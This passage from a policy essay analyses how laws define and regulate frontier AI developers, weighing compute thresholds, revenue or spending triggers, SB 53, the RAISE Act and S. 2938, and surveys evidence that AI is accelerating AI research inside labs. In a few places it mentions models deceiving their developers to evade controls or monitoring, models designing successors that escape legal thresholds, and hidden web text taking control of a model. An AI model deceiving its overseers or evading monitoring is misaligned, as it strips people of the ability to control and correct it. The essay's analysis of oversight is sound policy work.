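A fixed threshold becomes out of date as training methods improve. For example, if developers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, far below the American threshold. It would fall below the European threshold the next year. Developers can also derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its ability with a fraction of the compute.

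A threshold can also cover too many models. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be unremarkable by then, but their developers will still have to produce the paperwork. Heim and Koessler recognized that there would be reasons to lower a threshold, because methods improve, and to raise it, because computing gets cheaper and regulators learn which models are harmless. The United States had a similar problem with supercomputers in the 1990s. According to LawAI, export controls defined them by operating speed, the Clinton administration had to keep raising the figure as ordinary computers caught up, and the measure eventually became useless.

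The count may also miss abilities a model gains after pretraining, its main training run. Developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and by giving models more inference compute, the computation used to answer each question. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They said that fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent to the total, and that developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise a model's ability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

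Their recommendation now looks dated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes leading companies getting less than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs and turning to models that reason at length before answering. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" training compute, and one of its recitals includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so the total should also include reinforcement learning, at least when it happens before release. The computation a model uses to answer questions is harder to include. A model's training compute is the same whether it spends a second or a day on an answer, and Caputo thinks counting that computation would stretch the Act's wording quite far.

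A more basic problem for regulating recursive self-improvement is that even an accurate count of training compute doesn't show how a lab uses a model. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train could be answering customer emails or designing its successor, and the figure stays the same when the lab gives the model access to its training code. If automated AI research succeeds, it would also probably make training more efficient. A lab could then build a successor that is better at AI research than the original but falls below the threshold that covered the original.

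### Revising the number or testing the model

The obvious fix is to update the threshold regularly. The AI Act lets the Commission do this, and SB 1047 would have let a California agency do the same. Updates can be slow in the United States, where LawAI estimates that an ordinary federal rule takes several months to several years, including time for public comment. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold that took two years to update would have suited models trained with about a sixteenth of the compute of the newest ones. Congress can shorten the procedure. It should also give the agency explicit power to change the definition, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Even then, the power to change the number might not let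 the agency replace compute with a better measure.

Others would define frontier models by what they can do. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. Better training methods would not make such a definition obsolete. But good tests are hard to design, and LawAI adds that a model's abilities generally can't be measured until it has been trained. This is a serious drawback for a law about development, because by the time a test shows that a model can do the work of an AI researcher, the lab already has the model and may be using it.

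The AI Act combines the two approaches, since its legal test is capability and compute only creates a presumption. Caputo expects compute to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because the AI Office needs a quick way to decide which models to examine. That seems likely, given that it has 36 people to evaluate them. Combining the measures is still better than using either alone, because regulators can use compute to decide early where to look and capability tests to correct those decisions later. The compute threshold has to be low enough to catch efficient models, so some harmless ones will have to report too.

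### The four cases under a compute threshold

The image-generator start-up would have had no duties under SB 1047 and would have fallen below the executive order's main threshold. In Europe, it is far below the threshold for systemic risk, but if it trains a model somewhat larger than Stable Diffusion, it may exceed 10^23 FLOP and have to produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

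The firm with the health app also stays outside these rules, because it trains little or nothing. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would become a model provider only if it modified the frontier model using more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10^25 model above, that is more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which would cost millions of dollars. The AI Act also requires the lab to give the firm information about the model's abilities and limits.

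The three texts differ most on a large lab's unreleased research model. The executive order would have required a report during training, without restricting what the lab did next. SB 1047 would have applied before training began, and its ban on uses with an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have included research inside the company. Whether the AI Act applies depends on how it treats testing and internal use, which is unsettled. According to the *General FAQ*, a provider places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, so a model that helps to build a lab's next chatbot might count. All this assumes a model above the threshold, and an efficient successor might fall below it.

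A company that aims at superintelligence and sells nothing would also have come under the executive order and SB 1047 if its training run was large enough and, for SB 1047, cost more than $100 million. Neither required a sale. The AI Act is a weaker fit, because a company with no product has no internal processes that are essential to one. A company pursuing superintelligence through a new method with modest training runs would have escaped all three. Compute thresholds work best on companies that rely on expensive training runs, as the industry did in 2023. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold but limited its strictest rules to companies above a certain revenue, which would exclude a company with no sales.

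## 2025: rules that cover companies instead of models

A compute threshold gives a developer duties because of one model it has trained. In July 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed basing the duties on the company instead. Ball was a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* in 2024, Ball had objected to SB 1047 and to all regulation that targets AI models rather than people's conduct with AI. By 2025 he no longer thought that rules on conduct would be enough.

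### The case against model and use triggers

Their main evidence against compute thresholds is o1, a model trained to reason before answering, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat other frontier models at mathematics and coding. The much smaller o1-mini beat many of them too, although it was almost certainly trained with too little compute for SB 1047 to cover it.

They also expect the compute count to become harder to define. By 2025, industry observers estimated that training after the main run used 10 to 20 percent of a model's compute, up from about 1 percent. A statute must also specify whether the total includes work lost when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy.

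Their hardest example is an efficient successor that a covered model helped to design but that falls below the threshold itself. Legislators would have to decide whether the covered model's role makes the successor covered too. If it does, they would also have to decide whether the rule extends to models that the successor helps to design, and to designs that owe as much to human researchers as to the AI. Two states might decide differently, and labs would have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold.

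A trigger based on dangerous abilities has a different drawback, which is that it would discourage labs from looking for them. A lab would come under the rules only after finding, for example, that its model could deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to find out how serious the dangers are, so its coverage can't depend on already knowing that.

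Some dangers don't come from any one model. A lab might fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages its safety systems. Or it might own two models, a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each is fairly safe alone, but the agent could query the weaker model for the knowledge it lacks.

They argue that use-based rules apply too late. If a model learns during training to deceive people, the customer who runs it can't detect or repair the fault, and may be its victim. Legislators who regulate uses must also predict what people will do with a very general tool, and their rules can burden far more people than a law on labs would. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and corporate users too large to count as small businesses to write risk plans and impact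 assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, loans and other services. A company of that size that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because it determines who sees the ad.

That is a fair criticism of HB 1709, but it applies only to broad use-based laws. The Take It Down Act also regulates a use, but it imposes no requirements on employers.

### What a company rule would require

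Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier labs to banks. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because pills already on the shelf rarely become more dangerous when the manufacturer changes its procedures. But a bank's internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law supervises the bank itself. Labs are more like banks than drugmakers because they keep changing their models and attackers keep finding new ways to exploit those models.

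Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers a company that spent $1 billion on research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose another figure, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests. As an intermediate step, Ball and Ramakrishnan would also accept a compute trigger that imposes company-wide duties.

The proposal deliberately leaves the duties open. The lightest version would require labs to disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities they find. A stronger version could require written risk protocols, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest would treat labs like nuclear plants, with operating licenses, security clearances and continuous inspection. Under any version, nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a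 new one. A lab could report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or running, and report major decisions in between.

One objection is that a company could split its research budget among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Banking and labor law already deal with this by treating businesses under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the trick would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models made by companies far below the threshold, and they admit they have no very good answer to it. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure and expect the leading labs to need special rules even then.

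### Why a company rule reaches research

Rules that cover companies suit internal research because they don't depend on a release or on a particular model crossing a threshold. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025), Ball notes that regulating frontier firms could cover every model they develop, for internal or public use, as well as their research practices and security. Such rules would still apply if a lab built a more efficient successor model, because they cover the lab itself. They could also protect a training method that exists only as a few pages of notes and has no compute to measure.

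The remedy Ball proposed in that paper was voluntary. Private bodies authorized by the government would certify labs that opted in, and certified labs would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, so a company with no customers would have little reason to sign up.

### What California and New York enacted

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two levels of developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a general-purpose model that will take more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

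New York's law ended up nearly the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. A first violation can cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

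Both laws require a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what safeguards it would use. It must also cover the theft of unreleased models and the risks of using models in-house, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

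Neither law sets a safety standard that the framework must meet. A company can be fined for breaking a strict framework, even though it might well have complied by writing a weak one and following it.

The most important provision for unreleased models requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary, every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the company may set a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to it. Officials could therefore learn about the dangers of a model that the public doesn't know exists.

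All frontier developers, regardless of size, must report "critical safety incidents". Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. This category is useful for research models because it applies before anyone is hurt, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 might not count unless the models had also deceived the lab in this way.

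SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address these risks. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on the investigation of a report. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. An engineer whose only job is to make models faster doesn't get this protection, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

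New York added a form of registration. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies its main owners and contacts. It must also help fund the office that enforces the law, which is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's supervisor of banks and insurers, by paying a share of its costs. The office can write rules that require further reports.

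These laws only partly follow Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. Companies with more revenue have heavier duties, but the framework, the internal-use summaries and the incident reports all concern models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a large lab's research model designed a successor that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the lab could leave the successor out of all three. SB 53's whistleblower section covers general-purpose models of any size, so an employee could report a danger from the successor even though the company wouldn't have to.

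### A federal bill that names superintelligence

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks, and could change its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control. The definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to have all three characteristics.

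Developers' duties depend on a threshold of 10^26 training operations, not on this definition. There is no minimum size for the company and no requirement that the system be general-purpose. Developers would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. The program would also assess whether AI systems are approaching superintelligence, examine their ability to automate AI development, and propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. Using such a vague term only to guide research seems sensible, since a flaw in the definition would spoil part of a report but wouldn't put a company in breach of the law.

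The compute threshold would be hard to update because a new one proposed by the Secretary of Energy would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The bill was still in committee in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), which suggested that industry opposition might stop it.

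| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended | S. 2938 (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic trigger | General-purpose model above 10^26 operations | Same | Any AI system above 10^26 operations |
| Trigger for heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, with affiliates | Same | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
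| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation, for large developers only; $1,000 a day for failing to register | At least $1 million a day |

### Revenue, spending and declared purpose

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build superintelligence without selling other products first. A revenue test does not cover a company like this while it has nothing to sell, however much it raises from investors.

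If such a company trained a model above 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer in both states. It would have to report critical safety incidents, and it couldn't make false statements about catastrophic risk or, in California, retaliate against whistleblowers. It wouldn't need a framework or have to submit summaries about internal use. Frontier developers must also publish a basic report on each new model, but only when they release it, so this company might never have to publish one. The fines for failing to report an incident apply only to large developers, so hiding one would be illegal but wouldn't expose this company to a fine under either act.

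A large lab couldn't escape the law by moving its superintelligence project into a subsidiary, because the law would count affiliates' revenue together. But it wouldn't count investors' revenue for an independent company they don't control.

A spending test is a better fit, because research costs money whether or not anyone buys the result. But $1 billion a year is a high threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, so a company with an annual budget of $400 million could pay for one, and for a good deal of other research, without coming under the rule. A lower threshold would cover that company, but also more companies that are nowhere near the frontier. The law would also need to specify whether spending includes salaries paid in shares, or computing time that a cloud provider supplies in exchange for a stake.

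The simplest fix would be to apply the heavier duties to any frontier developer with either revenue above $500 million or research spending above a threshold lower than $1 billion. The 10^26 test would still exclude companies behind the frontier. California will have a chance to consider this change each year, because its Department of Technology must recommend, by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definition of a large developer so that it applies to "well-resourced" ones. That description would fit a company with billions from investors and no customers, though only the legislature can change the definition.

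Legislators could instead cover any company that declares it is trying to build superintelligence. This would be the most direct trigger but also the easiest to evade, because a company could call its project "advanced scientific software" and continue the same work. Such a rule would penalize companies for being open about their goals. It would also cover a three-person start-up that declared an unrealistic plan to build superintelligence.

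Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording has a better purpose test. Their $1 billion threshold counts only spending on research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing AI with broad abilities comparable to human ones or better. The word "foreseeable" would let a regulator consider budgets, experiments and internal plans as well as slogans. But arguments about a company's aims can take years, so purpose works better for deciding which spending counts than as a trigger on its own.

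### The case for regulating use instead

Many people think the law should regulate how AI is used, not its developers, whatever criteria determine which developers are covered. A 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use", takes this position. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that earlier technology laws regulated the browsers and websites people used, not the technical protocols underneath.

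In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, the computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) objects to testing models for dangerous capabilities before release and prefers continuous evaluation in the real world. He asks why the law should treat AI differently from people. Dhar and Sedoc (2026) argue in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* that it's practically impossible to guarantee that current AI will behave as people intend, so the law should deal with how people use it and with the consequences. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers can't manage the risk alone.

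Howell's point is compatible with company rules, and Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that some regulation of uses may be necessary. Stoica's proposal helps less with a model that never leaves the lab, because outsiders can't observe how it performs. Dhar and Sedoc's premise may even support regulating labs. If nobody can guarantee how a model will behave, a lab that gives a model access to the lab's code and servers is also a user, and perhaps the one taking the biggest risk. A use-based law could list AI research among its high-risk uses, but it would then in effect regulate development.

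The other main objection is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them, often to keep out competitors. a16z argues that making it harder for small companies to build models would give large ones another advantage and leave consumers with fewer choices. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in the outcome, but a compliance department does cost a small company a larger share of its income.

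A $500 million revenue threshold removes most of that problem. There is more reason to suspect that capture could affect what the rules require. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly requires other large companies to do what the leaders already did. The fines are also small, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold and far less for the leading labs. SB 53 looks more like a law that large labs can easily tolerate than one that protects them from competition.

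The laws in dispute are also a small part of AI legislation. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of state bills, found that most don't regulate how AI systems are built.

Defenders of rules for developers reply that some faults are much easier to fix at the source. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues that policy should shift its focus from AI's outputs to its inputs and the companies that build the models. Ball lists tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security vulnerabilities and making the model resistant to attack. Suppose 2,000 firms have built apps on a model with a flaw that lets hidden text on a web page take control of it. If the law regulates only the apps, every firm must look for the same flaw, even though none of them can retrain the model and the lab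 could fix it once for all of them.

This reply is strong for flaws in the model but weaker for harms that depend on context. The lab may not know that a health app gives advice on insulin doses, but the company that makes the app does.

### A game between a lab and an app firm

Regulating only the app firms can also make their products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a model from game theory. In its simplest version, a lab brings a technology to safety level *a*, and an app firm then raises it to *b*. Each pays for its own contribution, at a cost that grows with the square of the improvement. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. If they share it equally and every cost and price parameter is 1, their profits are:

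lab's profit = ½*b* − *a*²

app firm's profit = ½*b* − (*b* − *a*)²

Without regulation, each company does best by adding 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the app firm, but not the lab, to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.40. The lab can now stop spending on safety, because the law makes the app firm reach 0.40 on its own. The app firm would have added only 0.25 by choice. It still earns 0.04, so it stays in business, and the lab's profit rises to 0.20. As a result of the rule, the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and the smaller company bears the whole cost.

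Laufer and colleagues prove that, as long as both companies get some of the revenue, every game of this simple form has a minimum that backfires if it applies only to the app firm. This minimum is slightly below the level the companies would have reached anyway. A minimum at or above that level can't backfire.

Rules for both companies can do much better. If the lab must reach 0.50 and the finished product 1.00, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than either earned without regulation. Each company gains when the other spends more on safety, but neither can rely on the other to do so voluntarily, and the law requires it of both. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation, which is a more innocent explanation than regulatory capture.

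The result supports regulating labs as well as app firms, but not labs alone, because regulating only labs can also fail to achieve the highest levels of safety in the theoretical model. The result also depends on strong assumptions, namely that the regulator can measure safety as a single number and that the app firm can't switch to a safer AI model from a rival lab. The theoretical model also assumes that companies invest in safety only because customers pay for it, so it leaves out harm to strangers, such as an attack on an outside company. The general proof covers only the version with safety alone. For the version that adds performance, Laufer and colleagues computed the outcomes of nearly 50,000 games. They did not test the theoretical model on data from real companies.

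The result also depends on there being an app firm. A lab that keeps its model in-house has nobody to pass the cost to, so the result doesn't apply to internal research.

### The four cases under company rules

The image-generator start-up has no duties under SB 53, the RAISE Act or S. 2938, because its model is hundreds of times too small. A $1 billion spending test would exempt it as well.

The health-app firm is exempt in New York because companies that only license models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). SB 53 uses the same definition. S. 2938 is less clear because it covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold but doesn't define how much modification is substantial. A firm that fine-tuned the licensed model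 on medical records might have to join the federal testing program. The state laws give the firm some information about the model it licenses, but the risk assessments cover catastrophes, not bad medical advice.

The two state laws regulate the large lab's unreleased research model more closely than any use-based rule does. If the model is above the threshold of 10^26 operations, the lab must explain how it manages the risks of internal use, send summaries to the state and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need permission to continue. If the system replaced itself every two weeks, about six generations could pass between quarterly summaries. S. 2938 would let the Department of Energy demand the model's code and weights while the model was still in the lab, but the bill's ban on deployment covers only release outside the developer's custody. A full company rule like the one Ball and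 Ramakrishnan describe could also cover successors below the threshold, but whether it slowed the work would depend on the duties legislators attached to it.

S. 2938 would be the strictest of the three for the company that aims at superintelligence and sells nothing. It has no revenue test, so the company would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it refused to take part, like any other developer. The company might argue that a system it never sells is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the bill requires. The state laws would not require it to have a framework or file internal-use reports, and a $1 billion spending test would cover it only if it was very well funded. None of these rules would cover a company that reached superintelligence with little compute and a small budget.

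## 2025 to 2026: evidence of risk inside the lab before release

Several months before California passed SB 53, which requires reports on internal use, safety researchers were arguing that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the lab has access to it. An early example is *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In January 2025 many labs' safety policies, like METR's own earlier work, concentrated on testing a model before its public release. That schedule suits products such as cars and children's toys, whose main danger is to the buyer and begins after the sale. An unreleased model may already be writing code on the lab's servers, and a thief could copy it from there.

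*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, observes that labs will deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. Labs and independent experts say AI may match or surpass human abilities by 2030. If that happens, the first system to do so will probably be used only by the company that built it.

Labs have another reason to keep a model in-house if it speeds up AI research. They can benefit from using it immediately, but would lose some of their advantage by selling access to rivals. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased "Model 2". Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests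 that Anthropic may have held Model 2 back because it was specialized for internal work, was dangerous, or would help competitors.

How much this matters depends on how much AI research the models do. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues found that evidence on this question came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since voluntarily published a good deal more.

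### What the labs count

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines in production that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining code, so people wrote less than 20 percent.

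The 80 percent is the share of code that Claude wrote, not the share of decisions it made. If an engineer chooses a feature, asks Claude for the code, checks it and merges it, the lines count as Claude's. A lab could reach 100 percent while people still chose every project. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

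A second, more direct measure is how much of a lab's AI research AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish this, along with how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. By August 2026 Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February.

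IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded each kind of work on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI. At level 4, "AI-led", the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. At level 5, nobody needs to be involved. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none reached level 5.

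The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months is striking, even though Claude was grading Claude models. The result would be more convincing if people outside the company had graded a sample of the same tasks. The share of work AI leads also doesn't measure its share of progress, because deciding what the next model should be good at may matter more than hundreds of routine tasks. Even if AI led most tasks, recursive self-improvement would still depend on people as long as they had to do the tasks in between.

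OpenAI instead counts agent workdays per researcher, which rose elevenfold over five months of 2026, according to *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

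An agent workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures neither discoveries nor productivity. If a researcher goes from running one agent for four hours a day to running eleven for four hours each, her agent workdays rise elevenfold, even if ten of the eleven are repeating experiments that have already failed. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* instead values the researchers' usage at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Doubling every month, usage would grow thirty-two-fold in five months, so the choice between hours and dollars makes a large difference to how fast automation appears to be spreading.

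Success rates are more informative but less impressive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. The agents can sometimes do several days' work, but they still need supervision because they fail more than half of the half-day tasks.

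Surveys of researchers have their own problems. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the literal meaning of that claim, which is that the AI helps Anthropic as much as having employees who do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. In April, Redwood considered that very unlikely. Anthropic itself expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than the survey answers. METR (2026) thought an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed.

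An experiment would be better, but METR (2026) had problems with that too. It paid software developers to do some tasks with AI and others without, and a growing number refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the measured benefit is probably too low. Timing a task is also hard when the developer has several agents working on other things at once.

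### Why faster coding is not equally fast research

Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 50 to write and fix code, 30 to run experiments on scarce chips, and 20 to choose what to try and judge the results. AI then makes the coding ten times faster.

before: 50 + 30 + 20 = 100 days

after: 5 + 30 + 20 = 55 days

The project is now 100/55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the other work would still take 50 days, so the project could never be more than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, then

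overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 10. If AI later made the choosing and judging ten times faster too, the project would take 5 + 30 + 2 = 37 days. It would run 2.7 times as fast as at the start, and the experiments would take up four-fifths of the time.

As Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck. The company now has an automated reviewer check proposed changes first. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. AI now does part of the review that people used to do, and a lab might move closer to a closed loop through steps like this, without any sudden breakthrough.

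Amdahl's law also limits what can be inferred from Anthropic's most dramatic number. In a test of speeding up code that trains a small model, Claude's average improvement rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about fifty-two-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating the result as a real-world training speed-up, because the test covers one well-defined step and the starting code left a lot of room for improvement.

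### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside attempt to measure the combined effect. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small group spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The group concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace.

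The main published measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this estimate implies that it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

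These estimates are rough. Lorica reports that the acceleration could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and that it falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The result also depends partly on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Adding recent internal models makes a sustained acceleration much easier to see.

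Readers can't check METR's reasoning because, METR reports, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Even with that evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained quite uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. An assessment by one outside team with access to confidential data is better evidence than a company's blog post, but the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration still depends heavily on METR's judgment.

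The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company stated in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

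The difference matters because Anthropic had set its threshold at 2. Its safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, with automation as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has a conflict of interest in deciding for itself whether 1.97 counts as 2.

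### Whether the acceleration will continue

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out step by step how large AI's effect on researchers must already be if overall progress has doubled. The case for expecting much more acceleration starts from this estimate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Progress in AI comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times.

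Better methods in turn require researchers' labor and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a standard formula from economics:

rate of discovery = √(labor × experiment compute)

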